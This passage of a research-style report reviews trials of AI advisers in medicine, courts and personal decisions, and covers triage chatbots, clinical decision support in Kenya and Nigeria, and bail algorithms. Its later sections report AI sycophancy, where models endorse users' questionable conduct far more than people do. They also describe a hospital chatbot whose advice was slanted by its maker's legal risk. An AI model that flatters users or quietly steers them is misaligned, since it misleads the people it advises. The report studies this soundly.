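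Giving the doctor a larger stake in the outcome reduces the harm but may not remove it. If the doctor in the same model cared twice as much about patients' results, relative to the effort of investigating, they would continue to investigate after the AI system had ruled out a severe illness. Gross value would fall from 0.533 without advice to 0.505 with it, a drop of about 5% instead of 17.6%. Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations record how often staff order further tests or verify an answer after they start using AI advice, because a record of final decisions alone won't show that staff have stopped checking.

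Whether patients as a group lose also depends on how the doctor uses the time saved. The advice saves 0.244 of effort per patient and worsens decisions by 0.064. If the doctor spends that time on other patients, benefits to them worth about a quarter of the effort saved would make up the loss. Patients as a group lose if the doctor goes home earlier instead.

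## Trials of AI assistants that supply missing information

The radiologists and fact-checkers in these experiments had evidence of their own, and many of them combined it badly with the AI system's. Advice should be more useful to people who lack the relevant knowledge, such as someone who has never heard that a sudden headache can be dangerous. Several trials since 2024 have given AI assistants to such people. Most are in medicine, where researchers can ask doctors for the right answer and sometimes find out what happened to the patient.

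### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read scenarios in which they fell ill at home. They chose the service they needed, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best service for each of the ten scenarios, and four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, had listed the relevant conditions.

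The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of those not given a chatbot used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. The study took place between August and October 2024, and each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

When given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, people without a chatbot did so in 47%. All four groups chose the right service about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and they tended to underestimate how serious the illness was.

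Choosing the right service matters more than naming the condition, because it determines whether the person gets treatment in time. The models could have helped less with this choice, because on their own they got it right in only 56.3% of cases. Copying a model's choice exactly would have raised a person's accuracy by about 13 percentage points. The study is therefore strong evidence that people failed to get medical knowledge out of a chatbot, but weaker evidence that this failure made their decisions worse.

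### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the conditions the chatbots had mentioned, so readers can see at what stage the relevant ones were left out.

| | Share that include a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model talks to a participant | about 69% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

The score fell by about 26 points between the full scenario and the conversation, partly because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which gave the chatbot little chance to suggest anything else. One participant held back information on purpose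 to test the chatbot's suggestions.

The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia" in a message, although they weren't central to the case. Another recommended an Australian emergency number to someone in Britain. The worst example closely resembles the headache example in this report. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that typically causes a sudden, severe headache. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

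Participants lost at least another 34 points after the chatbot had named a relevant condition. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. They would have done nearly as well by picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Someone who doesn't know enough medicine to produce the answer may not know enough to recognise it in a list. Some participants relied on the chatbot's manner instead, and one explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

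The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and the people. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so naming more conditions gave more chances to be right. Most participants named only one or two. They were also healthy people reading about an illness, so they couldn't check a symptom that the description left out, and they had less reason to try hard than someone in pain. But they were not frightened, and fear might have made them worse at describing what was wrong.

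Testing the models with exam questions or simulated patients would have missed the problem. In several cases a model answered more than 80% of exam questions about a condition correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. When a language model played the patient in place of the participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than the real participants did, and it did poorly on different scenarios than they did.

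### Asking instead of waiting

Doctors ask about symptoms because patients may not know which ones matter. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested whether a chatbot that does the same gets better results. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit app users described their real symptoms to one of five randomly assigned agents based on Google's Gemini. One agent let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before settling on a final diagnosis. Two of these used questions taught to medical students, such as when the problem began and how bad it is, and two came up with their own.

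The researchers scored the agents on 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, checking whether it was among the agent's five most likely diagnoses. The interviewing agents were about 28% more accurate on average than the agent that let the user lead. Standard questions led to the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases and improvised questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Users evidently had useful information that they would give if asked.

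The researchers also gave some of the conversations to clinicians, who suggested the right diagnosis less often than the agents did. The clinicians had only the transcripts and couldn't ask questions, so the result is weak evidence of how the agents compare with a doctor seeing the patient in person.

Interviewing addresses the first loss that Bean and colleagues measured, which occurs between the scenario and the conversation. Breda and colleagues scored the agents' lists but not what people concluded from them or did next, and every participant had an agent of some kind. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a trial that offered 5,960 US adults either an ordinary chatbot or one of two agents that led them through preparing for a clinic visit. Clinicians rated conversations with the preparation agents as more comprehensive,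 and people who used them more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. This study has a similar gap, because it did not measure whether the visits went better.

### A safety net for clinicians in Kenya

Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide much of Kenya's primary care and often see patients without a doctor to consult. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, built a checker for them called AI Consult. It uses GPT-4o to read notes as the clinician types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician still decides what to do.

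*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians an AI decision-support tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. After a first month of getting used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

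The alerts alone had achieved much less. In the first month, treatment errors were only about 4% lower, which could easily be chance. AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians who couldn't see it, and when Penda compared the groups, it found that clinicians who saw red alerts left nearly as many problems unresolved as those who did not. Penda then coached clinicians, recruited enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool and told each clinician how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red signal fell from 35–40% to 20%. The gain that reviewers measured was therefore the combined effect of the alerts and the management campaign.

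Clinicians with the tool also seem to have learned from it. The share of their visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the share for clinicians without it stayed between 45% and 50%. This is some evidence that ready advice doesn't stop people from learning, at least over eleven weeks.

The study had weaknesses. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded it and helped analyse the results. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed about whether there was an error only somewhat more often than chance, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Penda also telephoned patients eight days after their visits, but about 60% did not respond. Among those who did, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

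In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning that within 14 days the patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care, or suffered harm or a serious lapse such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

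These raw figures slightly favour the officers without the tool, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of treatment failure by 23%. The two groups of officers were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at the Pipeline clinic the figures were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics than others, the raw totals mix the effect of the clinic with the effect of the tool. The estimates for individual clinics mostly favoured the tool, but each was very uncertain. The overall results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

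Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed notes from 2,000 visits and, as in the first study, preferred those of officers who had the tool. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The panel judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest. The behavioural penalty may therefore be large here. The tool cost four cents a patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

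### Checking the plan against the patient in Nigeria

Reviewers who read notes know only what the clinician wrote down. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided this limitation in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* by having a physician also examine each patient. The study covered 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and could revise it after receiving comments from a language model. The physician examined the patient separately, provided the treatment, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

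After reading the comments, the health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%. They reported after 95% of visits that the advice had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and in nearly as many of the revised ones. The share of plans that lacked a necessary medicine fell from 38% by 2.5 percentage points, while the number of tests that the physicians thought useless rose by about a quarter. These ratings come only from the later part of the study, because a software fault had previously always shown physicians the original plan first.

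The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infections and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. The results showed which patients had needed a test. The advice led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saved money and time. It also led them to add 27 anaemia tests, only one of which was positive. About 11% of all patients in the anaemia analysis had an abnormal result, so testing 27 at random would have found about three cases.

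Each patient's plan received an average of 3.8 suggested changes. About 53% of these would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers followed 37% of the helpful suggestions and 34% of the unhelpful ones, so they barely filtered the advice. Despite three years of training, they had the same difficulty as the British participants who chose from a chatbot's list of conditions.

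One possible explanation is that the health workers' notes left out information the model needed. The researchers tested this by rerunning the model with the physicians' descriptions of the symptoms in place of the health workers'. Its suggestions about tests improved a little, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

The physicians treated every patient, so the study measured the quality of plans that nobody carried out. The results also depended heavily on who judged the plans. Academic doctors from a teaching hospital in Kano reviewed the notes for 59 patients, chosen mainly because the on-site physicians had seen serious problems or large changes in the patients' plans. The academics found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower in the revised ones. For the same patients,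 the on-site physicians found a drop of about 4 points, which could be due to chance.

Much of this disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to treat it, and the academics considered this treatment more valuable than the on-site physicians did. The academics may have known more about the long-term risks, or the physicians, who had met the patients, may have doubted that they would keep taking the pills.

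### Why patients may not notice fewer errors

In all three studies, reviewers who read notes saw improvement, but the researchers could not show that patients were better off. Chance is one reason, because bad outcomes are rare in primary care. The number of patients that a trial needs in each group is roughly

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of patients with a bad outcome in the two groups. The 7.85 comes from the usual convention of accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. The formula gives about 2,300 patients per group. They then added half as many again, because patients of the same officer have similar results, which makes about 7,000 in total, and aimed for 9,000 to allow for patients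 they lost track of.

Halving treatment failures was a lot to hope for. If the tool had cut them by 13%, as it did treatment errors in the first study, the rate would have fallen from 2% to 1.74%. A trial would have needed about 128,000 patients to detect that drop, and one of the size they ran would have had only about a 12% chance of doing so. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference.

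The effect on patients is also likely to be smaller than the effect on errors, because many errors don't matter to the patient. Judging from Korom and colleagues' figures, reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Yet only about 4% of patients reached by telephone were not feeling better after eight days. Most people with a cold recover whatever the clinician prescribes. If one treatment error in 50 led to a failure within two weeks, an invented figure, the tool would prevent between one and two failures per 1,000 patients, a fall of about 7% that would be even harder to detect.

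Other errors have consequences that don't appear within 14 days. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a blocked nose. She thought he had a cold, but the tool prompted her to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have sent the boy home without the prompt. He would probably have recovered from the fever, and the trial would then have counted the visit as a success.

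Random disagreement among reviewers makes real improvements harder to see. A shared preference is more troubling because it can make care appear to improve when it hasn't. For example, an assistant that reminds clinicians to write more will produce fuller notes, which reviewers may mistake for better care. Korom and colleagues also had two of OpenAI's models rate the visits. Treatment errors fell by 19% and 22% in the models' ratings, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Perhaps models rate notes more highly when another model has prompted them.

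Reviewers who see the patient can still make mistakes. In the Nigerian study, 49 patients had a test result that suggested anaemia, but the on-site physicians had ordered an anaemia test for only four of them. A plan that matched the physicians' would have missed the other 45. The laboratory results are valuable because they don't depend on anyone's judgement, but they covered only three conditions.

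If the Kenyan trial was too small, the tool may be worth its four cents. If most of the errors the tool prevents are harmless, it needs to focus on the few harmful ones, and counting all errors alike will not show whether it does.

### Information that leans one way

Accurate information can also steer people in ways that reflect someone else's interests. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026, *Directional AI Advice*) ran a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. They offered randomly chosen patients a chatbot to consult before their appointment. Only 17% of those patients used it, so the trial also shows that an assistant that waits for questions can reach few of the people invited to use it.

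The chatbot added a warning 87.6% of the time when it mentioned antibiotics, but when it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any warning 94.5% of the time. Offering patients the chatbot lowered the share who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Total spending did not change. Patients offered the chatbot were less satisfied with their visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice.

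The researchers attribute this bias to legal risk. A company could be sued if its chatbot recommended a drug that harmed someone, while patients and the health system pay for unnecessary tests. A chatbot built this way behaves as though wrongly recommending a drug were very bad and an unnecessary test hardly mattered, whatever the patient thinks. Its answers look like plain information, so the patient doesn't see this weighting.

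It is unclear whether the patients were better off. Doctors in China often overprescribe antibiotics, so fewer prescriptions may be an improvement, but some patients may have gone without a drug they needed. Patients offered the chatbot were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but the researchers point out that this may reflect how people seek care rather than how healthy they were.

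### Outside medicine

Researchers have run far fewer trials on people who need other kinds of expert knowledge. Chen, Li and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment by Ash and co-authors, who gave randomly chosen voters a chatbot that answered questions about ballot initiatives. Downs thought voters rationally do without this kind of knowledge, but a chatbot makes it much easier to acquire. Researchers can test what voters know, and perhaps whether their votes match their stated aims, but they can't score the votes as right or wrong, because people with the same facts may want different things.

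Lawsuits have clearer outcomes. According to Chen, Li and colleagues, Shah and Levy (2026) found that generative AI has substantially increased the number of people who represent themselves in US federal civil courts. That study was not a trial of an assistant, and the increase may help people who would otherwise have given up a valid claim but hurt those who would have hired a good lawyer. To tell whether people gain or lose, researchers would have to follow similar people with and without an assistant until their cases ended.

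The experiment with fact-checkers had clear right answers, but the task resembled a quiz more than a decision about money or a court case.

### Newer models

The three models in the British study are no longer current, and both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. The findings about the models' own errors, such as the muddled emergency number and the opposite advice about the same headache, are probably out of date. Newer models may also choose the right service more than 56.3% of the time.

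In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the chatbot underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies in a test with 60 cases written by clinicians. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) replies that such failure rates depend partly on how testers set the questions. Neither test involved real users, so the results don't show what a frightened person would have told the chatbot or done with its answer.

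Better models may not fix the problems people have in using them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions with the help of a model. The researchers deliberately included some questions on which the model's answer or citations were wrong, and did not tell the physicians. The model made the physicians more accurate overall, but they also relied on it when they should not have. A more accurate model would mislead them less often, but they would still need a way to notice when it was wrong.

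People may also have less trouble choosing between suggestions if an assistant gives one recommendation, such as "go to hospital now, because this could be a bleed around the brain", instead of five possible conditions. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether better scores on medical tests would lead to better results for users or only widen the gap between scores and results. All five of the agents tested by Breda and colleagues used Gemini, and the ones that asked questions did much better, which suggests that design matters as well as the model.

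The trial size needed to measure a benefit to patients depends on how large the benefit is, not on how new the model is. A newer version of AI Consult that cut treatment failures by 13% would still need a trial of about 128,000 patients to detect the reduction. If it cut failures by half, a trial the size of the one in Kenya would probably be enough.

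## Advice about what outcomes are worth

In the medical trials, researchers could compare people's answers with a doctor's, but nobody can check in the same way whether someone gives an outcome the right weight, because the standard is the person's own considered judgement. Person B, from the earlier examples, knows that 5% of sudden headaches are serious but stays home, because B gives the harm of late treatment a weight of 150. B should go to hospital if B's considered weight is above 200. An assistant could describe the harm vividly, report how former patients feel, point out that staying home conflicts with something B has said, or recommend that B go. Any of these might correct B's valuation or replace it with someone else's.

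### Descriptions and other people's experience

A vivid description helps a person who knows the facts but hasn't imagined what they would mean. B may know that late treatment can leave a person unable to speak, but may never have pictured a phone call to a friend afterwards. If the description leads B to give the harm a weight above 150, and B still does so the next morning, it has corrected the weight. If the weight drops back to 150 once the picture fades, the description only frightened B into going.

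An assistant that describes only one of the outcomes can lead B to either choice, depending on which one it describes. Suppose B's considered losses are 400 for late treatment and 10 for going to hospital. A vivid account of a night in a crowded waiting room might make going feel like a loss of 30. Staying home, with an expected loss of 20, would then seem better.

Even a conversation designed to be balanced can change what people care about. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing three real dilemmas. Before writing about the second, some participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed set of considerations that the same models had produced. The researchers had told the models to support participants' thinking without recommending anything. On a standard values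 questionnaire completed afterwards, participants who had talked to a model gave more priority to their own interests and less to their relations with others than those who had only read the considerations. The difference was small to medium, and it had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone faced without AI.

The participants were advising strangers, and the researchers did not test whether the shift changed what anyone decided. But people often decide at the end of a conversation, when a temporary shift would matter most. Participants' opinions of the models did not predict how far their priorities moved, so asking users whether they like or trust an assistant is a poor way to tell whether it is influencing them.

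The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and co-authors in which a five-minute chat with a chatbot built to change people's moral judgements still had an effect two weeks later, while neutral chats had none.

Reports of how other people felt are closer to ordinary evidence. They correct a person's valuation when that person wants to know how an outcome will feel and resembles the people who lived through it. Because people often adapt to a disability better than they expect, these reports may support B's lower weight. An assistant that mentioned such reports only when they would lead someone to go to hospital would be persuading people, even if every report was true.

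How other people felt after a choice can't settle what the outcome is worth to someone who cares about more than feelings. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to look after her father, who has dementia, and an assistant tells her that, a year later, most people who chose a care home were less tired than those who gave the care themselves and felt no guiltier. She may be glad to know this and still think she owes it to him to do it herself. If the assistant treats this finding as the answer, it ignores her sense of duty and considers only how she is likely to feel.

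### Conflicts with what a person has said

Suppose B once told the assistant that losing the ability to speak was the worst thing they could imagine. The assistant could remind B of this and ask how it fits with staying home, without relying on anyone else's view of how bad that loss would be. This corrects B's valuation if B decides which attitude to change, and B may reasonably reply that the remark was an exaggeration.

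If the assistant assumes that the earlier remark was B's real view, it replaces B's judgement with its own. This risk grows as the record gets longer, because someone who has talked to an assistant for a year has probably said many conflicting things, and the assistant has to choose which to bring up. The owner of the smart pantry, who wanted to eat fewer Doritos, might be grateful for a reminder on an ordinary evening but annoyed by one at a birthday party.

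An assistant that knows a person's values can also argue more effectively. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people discussed US defence spending with chatbots that gave the same accurate facts but framed them in either pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. People moved towards the chatbot's position when the framing matched their own values, and tended to move away from it when the framing did not. The study was exploratory and covered only one issue. If the pattern holds more widely, an assistant can change B's mind more easily by appealing to what B cares about, whether or not B would later approve of the change.

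### What a recommendation adds

If an assistant asks B how bad each outcome would be and uses the answers, it is only doing B's arithmetic. If it uses weights its designers chose instead, it replaces B's valuation with theirs.

A recommendation may also affect a choice by making it worse to be wrong after going against it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who suffers an extra loss in that case. A doctor who ignores an algorithm's advice to order a test, for example, may find a missed diagnosis harder to defend. People who answer to nobody may feel the same extra loss, because people tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and the recommendation sets the point from which they measure both.

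In the headache example, an unnecessary trip has a loss of 10, and staying home with a serious cause has a loss 390 greater than going. Suppose that a mistake feels twice as bad to someone who made it against advice. The probability above which they go to hospital then depends on what the assistant recommended:

| Recommendation | Calculation | Goes to hospital when the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
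| None | 10 / (10 + 390) | 2.5% |
| "Go to hospital" | 10 / (10 + 780) | 1.3% |
| "Stay home" | 20 / (20 + 390) | 4.9% |

The risk here is the person's estimate after learning what they can from the recommendation, so the change in the threshold is in addition to any change in belief. Someone who puts the risk at 4% should go to hospital, because staying home has an expected loss of 16, but they stay home after being advised to.

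This effect can help a person who misvalues an outcome. B gives the harm a weight of only 150, so B's threshold without advice is 6.7%, and B stays home at a risk of 5%. The recommendation to go lowers the threshold to 3.4%, and B goes. If B's considered weight is 400, going makes B better off, even though B still gives the harm a weight of only 150.

But the same recommendation can harm someone whose valuation was sound. For the person who has spent years in and out of hospitals, another evening there has a loss of 30. At a risk of 5%, they should stay home, where their expected loss is 20. The recommendation lowers their threshold from 7.5% to 3.9%, so they go, and their expected loss is 10 higher. McLaughlin and Spiess note that the effect may improve decisions when the decider's losses differ from the designer's, but this is an improvement by the designer's standard, which the decider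 may not share.

They propose that the algorithm make no recommendation when it is least sure. They prove that if a "don't know" answer adds no extra loss, a designer can always arrange the recommendations so that expected loss is no higher than if either the person or the algorithm decided alone. For a home user, the algorithm should also make no recommendation when the answer depends on how much the person minds hospitals.

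### Evidence from Kentucky

McLaughlin and Spiess's paper is theoretical, but Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a similar effect among bail judges in Kentucky. The judges already had access to an algorithm's prediction of whether each defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require money for release when the predicted risk was low or moderate, but it did not change how the risk was calculated.

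Judges made lenient decisions about 50% more often in low-risk and moderate-risk cases after the change. Part of this increase could have come from judges who had ignored the predictions until the new policy told them not to. Albright estimated that judges were already using the predictions in about 80% of cases, and concluded that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for minor charges against people with no risk factors, where the prediction gave judges almost no new information.

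Albright's explanation for the Kentucky result is that judges who follow a recommendation take less of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. People at home with a headache don't have to worry about such blame, so the result may not carry over to them. Other evidence suggests that advice can have too much influence even where blame matters less. McLaughlin and Spiess mention experiments by Banker and Khetani in which algorithmic advice led people to choose dominated options, which no change in their beliefs about the risks could justify. They also mention a laboratory experiment in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020), which suggested that risk scores can make people too sensitive to risk at the expense of other considerations.

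### Judges who wanted something else

People also reject recommendations because they have different aims. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score when they sentenced people for certain felonies, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores influenced sentences. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for a recommendation of an alternative to prison or jail received sentences about 23% shorter than those who just missed it. Still, fewer than half of the people with that recommendation avoided prison or jail.

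Judges departed from the scores most clearly for young defendants. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young people had high scores. Judges often treated them leniently anyway, in keeping with a long tradition of seeing young people as less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that the scores raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

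The scores led to no clear fall in reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the judges had a goal other than reducing reoffending, without which letting high-risk people go would have wasted good information. They also suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated how badly judges predict. In the 2024 version of their paper, they report that strictly following the scores would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened young people's sentences. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight one gives to a defendant's youth.

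Other aims don't justify every departure from an algorithm's advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than chance. A judge who frees young people on principle will do so consistently and can explain why. Overrides that look random are harder to attribute to a considered view, although they might reflect several unrecorded aims.

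### Following personal advice

Most people who ask a chatbot about a job or a relationship have no official score to compare its advice with. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. In July 2025, 2,302 UK adults had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a personal problem involving health, work or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies or interests.

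Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. In the hobby group, whose chatbot also made suggestions, 59.5% said they had followed them. When the chatbot had personal information about the participant, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice.

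The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and other topics into a single well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up, the groups did not detectably differ, and the plausible range, from 0.07 points worse to 0.04 better, makes a large average benefit unlikely. For comparison, people who had followed the advice improved by 0.11 points more than people who had not. The same was true in the hobby group, so people who follow advice may simply be more ready to make changes.

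Most people in the trial said they had acted on the chatbot's advice after a single short conversation, but this doesn't show that the advice changed their decisions. Someone who was already planning to talk to their manager would still report having followed advice to do so. The trial also had no group that didn't use a chatbot, so talking about a problem and talking about a hobby might both have helped, or neither might have.

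Well-being after two or three weeks is also an incomplete test of advice about what matters. A person who ends a bad relationship may be miserable for a month but glad of the decision for years. Someone who starts visiting a difficult relative may never feel better for it and still think it was right. To find out whether the advice corrected anyone's valuations, the researchers would have had to ask people how much they cared about each outcome before and after the conversation, and later whether they stood by any change. The trial also covered only one session with an older model, with an extra filter that blocked potentially harmful replies.

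People's choices with money may be better evidence than what they report. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and carried out the winner's decision. Some participants first discussed the choice with GPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI model as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, differences that could easily be chance. The evidence that advice had no effect is only weak to moderate, so a small effect remains possible.

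The advice itself may explain the result. When the AI model suggested an amount to give, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model directly how it would divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in every one of 20 attempts. In conversation, it adapted its suggestions to what the participants already wanted. Advice like this is unlikely to replace or correct anyone's values, and people may readily follow it because it matches what they were going to do anyway.

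### Advice that agrees with the user

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed their behaviour in 51% of cases.

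HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), for example, describes someone who found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree. The top reply on Reddit said visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or did not. Those whose model took their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship. The effects in the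 imagined conflicts were larger. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones.

The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be why they made people less willing to apologise. If nobody mentions how hurt a friend was, a person can easily give the friend's feelings too little weight, and may regret that later if they value the friendship. But nobody knew who was right in the real conflicts, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

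Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval rather than with a neutral reply, because people often read neutral replies as agreement. The one-point difference therefore includes the effects of both flattery and criticism, and the study can't separate them. It also measured intentions, whereas Maier and colleagues found no change in what people gave.

Maier and colleagues also object to the comparison with Reddit, where arguing is normal. But Cheng and colleagues got similar results with other groups of human judges, and Maier and colleagues' own experiment supports Cheng and colleagues' main claim. In live conversations about the donation, 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the participant planned to do, compared with 47% of the human ones. Both kinds of adviser rarely disagreed outright.

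Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated flattering replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. A company that trains its model on users' ratings therefore has a reason not to challenge how users value outcomes, even when they are mistaken. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI model did not reduce its effect on their judgement. Cheng and colleagues argue that the purpose of advice is to challenge people's biases, and that agreement that people mistake for neutral advice could leave them worse off than no advice.

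### Could good advisers end human error?

Some people who write about the future of AI predict that capable advisers will put an end to serious human mistakes. The argument has three premises:

1. Where computers are more reliable than people and the stakes are high, it is irresponsible not to consult one. If thousands of lives depended on a game of chess, we would want a computer's advice on every move, even if a few strong players stayed to watch for faults.
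2. Computers are worse than people in other fields only because the technology isn't good enough yet. Sufficiently good AI could catch serious human errors in any field.
3. People will use such advisers for nearly all important decisions, because those who refuse will lose power to those who accept, and because the public will come to see refusal as reckless.

If all three are true, people could still make the final decisions and might still face problems that nobody could solve, but they would no longer fail through foolish mistakes.

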